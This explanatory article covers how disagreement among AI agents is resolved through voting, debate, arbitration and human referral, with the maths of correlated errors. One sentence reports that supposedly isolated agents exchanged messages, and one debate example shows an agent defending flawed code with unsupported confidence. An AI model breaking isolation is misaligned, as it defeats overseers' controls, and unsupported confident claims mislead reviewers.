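# Using disagreement between AI agents: voting, debate, arbitration and referral to a human

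## What the designs are and what disagreement can mean

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, and it can answer a question this way. An agent is a model, or one run of a model with its own instructions, that returns an answer or proposes an action. Engineers who do not want to rely on one answer can put the same question to several agents. The answers often differ. To get a single result, the engineers can count votes, let the agents criticise one another, have another model decide, or hand the case to a person. Research on the subject is new. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) found 14 studies of debate between language models from 2023 and 70 from 2025, although its search stopped in July of that year.

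Software code review shows what is at stake. A second engineer normally reads a change before it goes live, but AI tools now write code faster than people can review it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, an automated system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes at the company and merged more than 331,000 of them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes agents that look for bugs in parallel, check their findings and rank them by severity, while a person decides whether to approve the change.

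Suppose an online shop has a code change waiting for release that stores product prices in memory for ten minutes at a time so that pages load faster. Five agents read the change and say whether it may go live. Three approve it and two reject it.

### What each design does with a three-to-two split

Under a plurality vote, the change goes live. This rule picks the most common answer, even if no more than half the agents gave it. Most papers on language models call this majority voting, and plurality and majority rules give the same result with five agents and two possible answers. The agents' reasons don't affect the result, so the change goes live even if the two rejections mention a serious fault that the three approvals do not.

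In a multi-agent debate, agents with the same goal read one another's answers over several rounds and may revise their own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write each round as a function: agent i's answer at round t depends on the question and on the answers that it can see from round t − 1, its own included. After T rounds the agents vote, so a plain vote is a debate with T = 0. In the shop, the objectors might persuade the other three, or give way to them, or nobody might move. A unanimous result does not reveal how the agents reached it. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, describe a case in which one agent approved some code and a critic pointed out a real bug. The first agent replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the bug dropped out of the final review. (Despite the paper's title, those two agents were cooperating.)

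In an adversarial debate, the designer appoints one agent to argue for release and another to argue against it, rewards each for winning, and has a judge, either a person or a model, rule on the exchange instead of counting votes. The three-to-two split matters at most as a reason to hold the debate. Many systems only approximate this design, assigning the sides in the agents' instructions. Motger and colleagues, for example, list prosecution and defence agents that argue over whether a news item is fake. They warn that fixed sides may create a conflict where the task has none. Even if the shop's change is harmless, the opposing agent must argue against it.

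An arbiter is a rule or a model that takes the five outputs and selects one, merges them or passes the case on. It might choose the minority's answer because only the minority cited a line of code, or merge the two positions by approving the change for product pages only. Qiu and Gill tested a code-review arrangement of this kind, called MARS. Three reviewers separately return accept or reject, with a confidence score and reasons, and a "meta-reviewer" reads the three reviews and the code and decides.

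Referral passes the case to a human. The change waits, and an engineer receives it with the five verdicts and their reasons. The designer has to choose the trigger, which could be any vote that isn't unanimous or only the closest splits. A system without an engineer can abstain, which in the shop means leaving the change unreleased. Designers often combine an arbiter with referral. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026), GPT-5 adjudicated when other models disagreed about whether build-and-test scripts followed good practice, but 424 of the conflicts, or 43%, still needed a person.

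### How one model gives several answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, so an early draw can change the whole argument. For example, a run that happens to start with page speed may never mention the checkout.

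A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely token when it samples the next one. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that after writing its reasoning, the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.4. At τ = 1 these probabilities stay the same. The probability of "approve" rises to 0.69 at τ = 0.5, falls to 0.55 at τ = 2, and approaches 1 as τ approaches zero. Since many lines of reasoning can end in the same verdict, *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all the reasoning paths that lead to it. At lower temperatures, the model explores fewer paths and its answers are more consistent.

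*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that uses this variation. The method samples many reasoning paths from one model and keeps the most common final answer, on the assumption that faulty paths are less likely than correct ones to reach the same answer. That assumption is plausible for slips, but less so for a misconception that every run shares.

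Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, most of the variation users see comes from the way servers batch requests. The batch size depends on the server's load, and it affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks.

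The simplest panel is one model run five times. Designers can also give each run different instructions. *DiscoUQ* (2026) creates five agents this way: an analytical reasoner, a devil's advocate, a knowledge-focused agent, an intuitive responder and a systematic verifier. Agents can also read different material or run on different models. Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues coded, 81.5% used the same model for every agent and 27.8% mixed models, with some designs trying both. Varying the instructions is easier than adding a second model but perhaps less effective, as the survey cites work in which distinct personas did not reliably lead to distinct reasoning. Agents built on one model may also fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Such error correlation makes their agreement weaker evidence than the number of agents suggests.

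### Four sources of disagreement

The shop's split vote could come from random variation, a difference in knowledge or ability, an ambiguous question, or a difference in objectives. These causes need different remedies, even though they would all produce the same tally.

Agents can disagree because of random variation alone. If five agents are runs of one model with the same instructions, and each run approves a change with probability 0.6, the panel will split three to two for approval 35% of the time and reject the change 32% of the time. More runs make the majority verdict more consistent. With 51 runs, the chance that most of them approve rises to about 93%. The extra runs establish the model's usual answer, which may still be wrong. An easy test for random variation is to run the same agent again on the same change and see whether it gives a different verdict.

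Suppose instead that the two objectors read the checkout code and saw that it charges the stored price, so a customer may pay a price that the shop replaced nine minutes ago. The other three never opened that file. Running every agent a hundred times would reproduce the same split with larger counts. Better evidence would help, either from showing all five agents the file or from running a test that changes a price and then places an order.

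Models can differ in this way even when their overall scores match. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro (12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Any two models with accuracy above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions. Each question has one right answer, so when two models disagree, at least one is wrong.

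In Qiu and Gill's review procedure, a critic that disagrees with the reviewer must either cite code that contradicts the reviewer or label its objection as an unproven concern, in which case the reviewer must find code that settles the matter. They tested this rule on 100 real code changes by matching the agents' comments against those of human reviewers. The rule raised F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and unfounded comments, from 0.457 to 0.533, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer. However, they wrote the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark, so part of the gain may not carry over to other code.

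Agents can also disagree because they have answered different questions. If five agents are asked only whether the change is "safe", three may take this to mean that the site will not crash, and two that no customer will see an old price. Whoever wrote the instructions can remove the split by asking a clearer question.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers evidence that ambiguity explains a good deal of disagreement in text classification. It set one human coder aside and sorted the texts by whether two others agreed. In the more reliable of the datasets, 13 models matched the coder set aside about 89% of the time on texts where the other two had agreed, and 66% of the time where they had not. The models also differed more among themselves on the contested texts. However, people may disagree about a text because it is difficult, even when the question is clear.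 *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) offers contrary evidence for numerical scores. It had models from seven providers score company earnings calls and found no systematic link between disagreement and readability in its fuller analyses. Much of the disagreement seemed to come from particular models responding in their own way to particular texts.

One method tries to measure how much of the uncertainty is due to the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) has a model write several clarified versions of a question, collects answers to each, and splits the total:

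H(answer) = I(answer; clarification) + average H(answer given the clarification)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are. It is zero when the agents are unanimous and one bit when they split evenly between two answers. I is mutual information, the part of that spread that disappears once the clarification is known. Suppose the agents in the shop are evenly split and "safe" has two equally likely readings. If they all reject under the strict reading and approve under the lenient one, the whole bit is due to ambiguity. If they remain evenly split under both readings, none of it is, and the method attributes the remainder, here the whole bit, to lack of knowledge. That would be a mistake in a panel whose agents pursue different objectives, because the remainder would also include disagreement caused by those objectives.

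The line between ambiguity and ignorance is also less clear than the equation suggests. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) notes that ambiguity depends on what the answering model knows. To an agent that knows the shop's written policy on old prices, the word "safe" is not ambiguous. The same paper cites a finding by Su and Cardie that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked directly, but answer it anyway in ordinary use. A panel may therefore return five confident verdicts on a question that needed rewriting.

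Finally, the agents may have different objectives. All five have read the checkout code, agree that roughly one order in ten thousand will go through at an old price, and understand the question the same way. Three have instructions to keep pages fast, and two to protect customers from wrong charges. More runs or tests will not resolve this, so somebody with authority over the shop has to decide how many wrong charges a faster page is worth. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues that on questions of value, disagreement may be a stable property of the case, and proposes using the pattern of reasons and decisions to choose between deciding, inquiring further and escalating. In its check on content moderation, the pattern it calls convergent disagreement tracked conflicts between people's norms most strongly, which is consistent with this argument.

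Real disagreements are not always so easy to classify. In *Doc2CI*, Ghaleb (2026) asked 16 models to write configuration files for services that build and test software, with the temperature at zero, so random sampling can explain little of the difference between their outputs. He examined 86 cases in which the best and worst outputs scored far apart when compared with an example from the official documentation. Broken output explained only 18. In 51, the models differed over how much to write, typically because one returned the short fragment in the documentation and others built a complete, often valid, file around it. A faulty reference answer explained 15 more, and the remaining two had several valid answers. Most of these cases called for specifying the length of the output or correcting the reference answer, rather than using a stronger model. Ghaleb chose the cases for their wide score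 gaps, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary disagreements, let alone for approve-or-reject verdicts.

### Three purposes

The right design also depends on whether the designer wants the panel to improve accuracy, warn of errors, or balance several goals.

If the aim is accuracy, the question has a right answer and the system should return it more often. The designer can discard the tally once a vote or an arbiter has produced the result, but needs to keep it if the aim is to warn of possible errors. *DiscoUQ* starts from the share of agents behind the winning answer, 0.6 in the shop, and adds features such as whether the two sides cite the same evidence and how early their reasoning diverges. Whether such signals predict error has to be tested. A debate that brings all five agents to agreement could improve accuracy but remove the warning, because a contested change would then look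 the same as an easy one.

RADAR is a cautious design that works very differently from a vote. A change does not qualify for automatic acceptance if the reviewing model detects any risk signal or reports a confidence below 8 out of 10. This rule will probably hold back many harmless changes, so it is a poor way to minimize wrong verdicts, but it is reasonable where a bad release costs far more than an engineer's time. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. But RADAR selects low-risk changes to begin with, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the automated review contributed.

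When the aim is to balance goals, there may be no right answer. If three agents are assigned to page speed and two to accurate charges, speed wins the vote whenever the two goals conflict. Adding two more agents for accurate charges would reverse the outcome, even though nobody would have learned anything new about the change or decided that wrong charges matter more than slow pages.

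## Choosing agents whose mistakes differ

A vote can correct an agent's mistake only if enough of the other agents get that case right. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows how much a group can gain under favourable conditions, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists. Each voter chooses one of two alternatives, only one of which is correct. The voters are equally competent, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. They also vote independently, so learning that one voter is wrong does not change the chance that another is wrong. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty.

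Suppose there is a correct verdict on the shop's code change, and each of the five agents has a 70% chance of finding it. The majority is right if three, four or five agents are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three agents are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right. The panel is therefore right 83.7% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 31.7%, so the vote does worse than a single agent.

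Equal competence matters too. If an agent that is right 90% of the time votes with two independent agents that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker agents sometimes outvote the better one when it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that adding less competent members can make a group less reliable.

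### What correlation does to a vote

AI agents rarely meet the independence condition. Suppose that the shop's five agents share one answer in half of all cases, which is right 70% of the time, and vote independently in the other half. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.837 = 0.768 of cases, or about 77%, so half of the gain from voting is lost. Even a huge panel of this kind could not exceed 85%.

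Correlation also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that the answer is right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. If the five agents are independent, they are unanimous 17% of the time and right in 98.6% of those cases. If they share an answer half the time, they are unanimous 59% of the time but right in only 74% of those cases.

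A common way to summarise the loss is the effective number of agents. Score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let r be the average correlation between the scores of two agents. It is zero if their failures are unrelated and one if they always fail together. With n independent agents, each right with probability p, the share that is right has variance p(1 − p)/n. Correlation adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p) for every pair. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, this multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, which is the same as having fewer independent agents:

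effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the half-shared example, r is 0.5, so the five agents count as 5/3, or about 1.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of 1/r, so no panel with this correlation can count as more than two agents.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. In a simulation, independent judges with the same error patterns scored about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. However, Kohli took the most common label among 100 people as the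 right answer, and people disagreed about many of the questions. Some of the "errors" may therefore be defensible readings, and the correlation could be lower on clearer tasks.

The effective number is a useful warning, but it does not determine how accurate a vote will be. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the accuracy by treating the panel as that many independent voters. This predicts 71% for the half-shared panel, when the true figure is 77%. With unlimited agents, it predicts 73%, when the true figure is 85%. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) attributes the gap to the cases where the agents vote independently, in which a larger panel keeps improving even though the effective number has almost stopped growing. Two panels with the same r can therefore gain very different amounts from a vote.

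Designers should also calculate correlation from the agents' errors, not their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated a correlation of about 0.52 between the outputs of five models, which would make them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. But good agents agree partly because they are right, so the 0.52 figure probably overstates how correlated their errors are.

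A different model of correlation assumes that some questions are hard for everyone. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each agent a hidden score on each question, made up of a component that all agents share and noise of its own. The agent errs if the score falls below a threshold. If ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores and each agent is right with probability p, the error rate of an unlimited panel cannot fall below

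Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This limit holds even for the best possible way of combining the answers. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.55 among 12 models. For agents that are each right 80% of the time, that would put the floor at about 13% error. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the same limit for majority votes.

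### Evidence that agents fail together

Engineers relied on independence long before language models. In N-version programming, separate programmers write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version ran on a million random test cases.

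Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. If failures at those rates were independent, more than one program would be expected to fail on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed. Some shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and did not conclude that N-version programming never works. When supporters of the method criticised the experiment, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined one aspect of it, the statistical independence of failures.

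The students had instructions not to discuss the project, so keeping people apart was not enough to make their mistakes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing causal with probabilistic independence. Voters who never influence one another can still err together because they saw the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. Overlapping training data is an obvious possible cause of shared errors in language models. Separation is still necessary because agents that can read one another's answers may copy them. A designer has to check that the agents really are separated, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

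Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This avoids counting two good models as similar merely because both are usually right. On Helm, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give one third. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

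More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models shared a developer. On Helm, when both models were wrong, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average model about 5.5 percentage points more often. Sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, but a standard deviation of accuracy added only about 1.4.

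It isn't clear how much of this comes from the models and how much from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so one third is a low baseline for any set of test-takers. Designers have to worry about tempting options whatever the cause, because they can lead a vote to the wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key, however, would make a panel look worse than it is, because accurate models would be marked wrong together for giving the correct answer.

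*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) shows the effect on an actual vote. It tested 15 models, without internet access, on 305 four-option questions. The vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models failed some of the hardest questions for reasons that no panel of them could avoid, such as a missing document or a court ruling issued after their training.

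Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but this depends on what the vote is compared with. The vote scored far higher than the models' average of about 0.75, which is the expected score of a model picked at random. It scored lower than the best model, but a designer needs scored questions to know which model that is. The weaker models do not fully explain this shortfall, because 15 agents with the same scores and independent errors would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

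At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This best-of-set accuracy is the upper limit for any rule that only selects among the models' answers. Manrique and colleagues take it to mean that the models collectively "know" the answer. That seems too generous, because 15 agents guessing at random among four options would reach 98.7% by the same measure. High best-of-set accuracy is encouraging only if something can pick out the right answer, and an arbiter that shares the agents' errors may not be able to.

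### Ways to get different mistakes

The easiest way to get varied answers is to sample one model several times. The runs are independent on any given question, but they don't meet the conditions of Condorcet's theorem across a set of questions, because the model's chance of being right varies from question to question. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. A single run then scores 70% overall, and a vote of five runs on two-way questions scores 71.5%. With unlimited runs the score falls to 66.7%, because the model's most common answer wins every vote and is wrong on a third of the questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that, in general, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one.

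Raising the temperature makes the runs differ more, but the vote still fails wherever a wrong answer remains the most common. The increase in variety may also be small. Wu and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that code from one model lacked variety and that changing the temperature or the instructions did not fix this. In Kohli's panel of different models, the effective number stayed between about 2.0 and 2.5 across two temperature settings and three versions of the instructions.

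That is only weak evidence against personas, since varying the wording of a task differs from giving each judge a different character. Still, telling one run to be a sceptic and another to be a security expert doesn't add to what the model knows. A persona seems more likely to help when it changes what the agent looks at. For example, an agent told to trace every use of a stored price would reach the shop's checkout code, while an agent told only to be critical might not.

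Using models from different developers can help more, but how much depends on the task. On the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found hidden-score correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. The gap was smaller on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with correlations of about 0.8 within families and 0.6 to 0.7 between them. When the task was to say whether film reviews were positive, the average correlation over all pairs was 0.90, which left little variety for any selection method to use. Models from different developers can also be more alike than models from the same one. On the Colombian questions, Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Google's Gemini rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models generally grouped by ability.

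Giving the agents different information addresses one of the common causes of their errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a single model to build three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings, each given different examples. A majority vote reached 87.7%, better than any of the three, even though each classifier shared at least 70% of its errors with one or both of the others. By contrast, a vote among Kohli's nine models did not clearly beat the best of them. The two tasks are too different to prove that varying the information works better than varying the models, but the comparison suggests that designers should try varying the information.

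Agents given different information still each need enough to do the task well. If three of the shop's five agents never see the checkout code, their mistakes will differ from those of the other two, but they will also make more mistakes and can outvote the other two. It would be better to give all five the code, plus a different extra source each, such as a test run, the record of past pricing faults or the shop's written policy.

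### Selecting agents by their joint errors

None of these methods guarantees that the agents will fail on different cases, so the designer has to measure how often their mistakes overlap. Suppose the shop knows the correct verdicts on 500 past changes, and its current agent is wrong on 100 of them. Candidate B is wrong on 90, including 80 that the current agent also gets wrong. Candidate C is wrong on 110, but the current agent gets only 30 of those wrong. B is more accurate than C, but at least one agent is right on 84% of the changes when the current agent is paired with B, compared with 94% when it is paired with C.

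Turkmen and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They prove that if the agents' errors are independent, the best panel of a given size simply consists of the most accurate agents. For correlated errors, they look for the panel whose answers have the most mutual information with the truth, meaning that the answers remove as much uncertainty about it as possible. The procedure starts with the single most informative agent. Using scored questions, it then estimates how much each remaining agent would add to what the panel already reveals, picks the one that adds most, and repeats until the panel is full. If the pattern of errors does not depend on which answer is true, the gain from a new agent is

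I(its answer; truth) − I(its answer; panel's answers) + I(its errors; panel's errors)

Under the formula, an agent scores higher for accuracy and lower for repetition. More surprisingly, it also scores higher for errors that are related to the panel's. An exact copy of an existing agent still gains nothing, because the terms cancel, but other patterns can be useful. Suppose agents A and B are each right 80% of the time, independently, and C is wrong exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. Either all three are right or exactly two are wrong, so a majority vote succeeds only 64% of the time. But anyone who knows the pattern can always work out the right verdict, which is "approve" if an odd number of agents approve and "reject" otherwise. Real agents' errors won't follow such a convenient pattern, but the example shows why pairwise difference alone is a poor guide.

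Turkmen and colleagues exploited such patterns by replacing the vote with a table that records which verdict was usually right for each combination of answers. On true-or-false versions of the medical questions, five agents chosen by their method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate agents. Their method picked two OpenAI models and one each from the Qwen, Kimi and Gemini families, while ranking by accuracy picked four OpenAI models in a row. A method that only balanced accuracy against repetition picked a model with 66% accuracy as its second member, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

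These gains are modest. In one run the best single model had an error rate of 16.9%, so adding four more agents reduced errors by only a little over half a percentage point. Larger panels can also be worse when the designer has to learn the patterns from data. On the MMLU questions, all 13 models together had an error rate of about 17.1%, compared with 14.1% for six models chosen by joint error. Thirteen agents can produce 8,192 combinations of two-way answers, and there were only 8,000 scored statements to learn them from. With 500 past changes, the shop could learn the patterns of three or four agents, but not of a dozen.

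## Counting votes

In a vote, each agent answers before seeing the others' answers. Software then puts the answers into a comparable form and counts them, and a rule the designer set in advance breaks any tie.

Having agents answer separately prevents the copying mentioned earlier. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Voting or Consensus?* that agents in a discussion often polished the first agent's answer instead of offering their own. Making every agent write its own first draft raised accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions.

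Putting answers into a comparable form can lose votes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to judge how likely various statements about events were to be true and to give the probability on a final line in a set format. At first, Gemini Flash gave no readable probability for 88% of the statements, and Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 22.6% of them. Asking again recovered most of the missing answers. Dropping them instead would have left Gemini Flash out of the count for most statements.

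The order of the options can also affect the count. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) had models predict whether mothers in India would listen to a recorded health message. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A 76% of the time and a small Qwen model 21%, while GPT-4o chose it about half the time. Shuffling the options separately for each agent stops a bias toward one position from consistently favoring the same answer.

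Free-form answers need to be grouped by meaning before they are counted. Suppose the shop asks its five agents to name the worst fault in the code change. Two reply "memory use will grow". The other three reply "checkout charges the stored price", "a customer may pay an old price" and "orders can go through at an out-of-date price". The memory fault wins with two votes if the software counts identical strings, but the price fault wins by three to two if it groups the answers by meaning. One way to group the answers is to ask a model whether the two answers in each pair imply each other.

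The grouping model can therefore determine which answer wins. A model that is too strict splits the votes for one answer across several groups, while one that is too loose may merge "product pages can show an old price", which the shop might accept, with "checkout can charge an old price", which it would not. The model may also match the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, so the groups depend on the order of comparison. Asking the agents to choose from a fixed list avoids these problems, if the designer can write the list. For numerical estimates, which rarely match exactly, a median works better than a vote. Chuang (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, found that the median of a model's sampled estimates was more accurate than its most common one.

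Ties are common when the panel has an even number of agents or there are more than two options. Breaking them at random favours no agent, while taking the first answer on the list favours whichever agent the designer put first. Anyone who chooses the tie rule after seeing the votes can choose the winner. In the shop, a tie should probably delay the change, since a delay does less harm than a wrong charge.

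### Rules for picking a winner

Under a plurality rule, the answer with the most votes wins. A majority rule requires more than half of the votes, a supermajority rule requires a larger share, such as two thirds, and a unanimity rule requires all of them. The last three rules can end without a winner, so the designer also has to decide what happens then.

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs, which is how *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* treats the choice. Suppose that the shop's five agents are independent and that each judges 70% of changes correctly, whether the change is faulty or harmless:

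| Approvals required | Faulty changes released | Harmless changes released |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 52.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 16.8% |

When faulty and harmless changes are equally common and a bad release does ten times as much harm as a needless delay, requiring four approvals gives the lowest expected harm. If a bad release does twenty times as much harm, requiring unanimity gives the lowest. Under the two stricter rules, agents that tend to make the same errors would let through more faulty changes than the table shows.

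Ranked voting counts each agent's lower choices as well as its first. In the version that Kaesberg and colleagues tested, the software adds up each option's positions in the agents' rankings, and the lowest total wins. Suppose the shop can release the change, release it for product pages only, or reject it. Two agents prefer full release, two prefer rejection, and all four put partial release second. The fifth puts partial release first, then full release. In a plurality vote, full release and rejection tie at two votes each. The ranked totals are 10 for full release, 11 for rejection and 9 for partial release, so partial release wins with only one first-place vote. This method is attractive when a compromise is a real option, but on a factual question, an answer that most agents rank second may be wrong.

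### Giving better agents more weight

If some agents are more accurate than others, the designer can count their votes for more. For a two-way question, the best weight for an independent agent that is right with probability x is its log-odds:

weight = log(x / (1 − x))

If an agent is right with probability x, its independent vote multiplies the odds of its answer by x / (1 − x). Adding the natural logarithms of these factors, which serve as the weights, is equivalent to multiplying the odds. Suppose the two agents that reject the shop's change are right 90% and 80% of the time, and the three that approve it are each right 60% of the time. The rejections have weights of 2.20 and 1.39, a total of 3.58 before rounding. The approvals have weights of 0.41 each, a total of 1.22. Rejection wins, although it lost the plain count by three to two. If faulty and harmless changes are equally common,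 the odds that this one is faulty are 36 to 3.375, a probability of about 91%.

The result depends on those starting odds. If 95% of the shop's changes are harmless, the same votes imply only a 36% chance of a fault. That may still be a good reason to hold the change, but the weighted vote alone no longer shows that a fault is likely.

Ai and colleagues extend the formula to K options, where the weight becomes log((K − 1)x / (1 − x)). They prove that no other rule is more accurate if the agents' errors are independent given the right answer, every option is equally likely to be right, and each agent's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. Equally accurate agents get equal weights, so there is no reason to weight repeated runs of one model.

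The weights normally require scored questions, but Ai and colleagues also estimated them without an answer key. If two agents err independently, they should agree with probability

xᵢxⱼ + (1 − xᵢ)(1 − xⱼ) / (K − 1)

The observed rates of agreement among several agents are enough to estimate each one's accuracy. Using these estimates with four models raised the score on MMLU from 89.3% for a plain vote to 90.4%, though the best single model scored 91.0%. On questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, the score rose from 17.2% to 24.8%. Manrique and colleagues wrote that no rule working without an answer key could recover the right answers that a majority had missed on their Colombian law questions, which seems too strong as a general claim. The method may overrate agents that share errors, because they agree often.

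Learning the weights from questions with known outcomes avoids relying on agreement. Douven fitted them on 160 prediction-market questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after the training data of all 15 models ended. The weighted forecasts had a lower Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better) than every individual model and every unweighted average he tried, including the median. A small neural network did no better than simple linear weights. The models were still much less accurate than the prediction market, even when Douven used its prices from the dates their training data ended.

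### What happens as the votes increase

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and each independent vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and 35% and 25% chances of going to the two wrong ones. The right answer is the most likely choice, though it lacks a majority. If ties break at random, a plurality vote is right 44% of the time with five votes, about 71% with 101 and about 97% with 1,001. If a wrong answer has the 40% share instead and the right one has 35%, the right answer wins about 28% of the time with 101 votes and 3% with 1,001, so adding votes makes an error almost certain.

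The pace depends on the gap between the leading answers. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that if the right answer leads with probability p₁, the chance that N votes miss it is at most the sum, over each wrong answer k, of

exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²)

If an agent gives the correct answer in 40% of samples and two wrong answers in 35% and 25%, a plurality vote needs roughly 800 samples to be right 95% of the time. If the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, it needs about 50.

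A real set of questions contains both easy ones, where the model's most common answer is right, and hard ones, where it is wrong, so accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 label 500 claims as supported, refuted, disputed or lacking evidence. Accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. On one easy claim, a single call was right 67% of the time, so voting helped. On a hard one, 34% of calls gave the right label and 56% gave the same wrong label, so voting made things worse. The early calls gained more on the easy claims than they lost on the hard ones, but once the easy claims were almost always right, further calls only increased the errors on the hard ones.

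For two-way questions, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of calls. If a share α of the questions is easy, with each call right with probability p₁ above one half, and the rest are hard, with probability p₂ below one half, the peak comes at about

2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

Take the earlier example of a model that is right 90% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 30% on the rest. The formula gives 3.3. Direct calculation agrees: accuracy rises to 72.0% with three calls before the decline described earlier. This pattern needs p₁ + p₂ to exceed one and enough easy questions, in this case more than 54% of them. (Chen and colleagues state the second condition with the inequality reversed, but the calculation contradicts that.)

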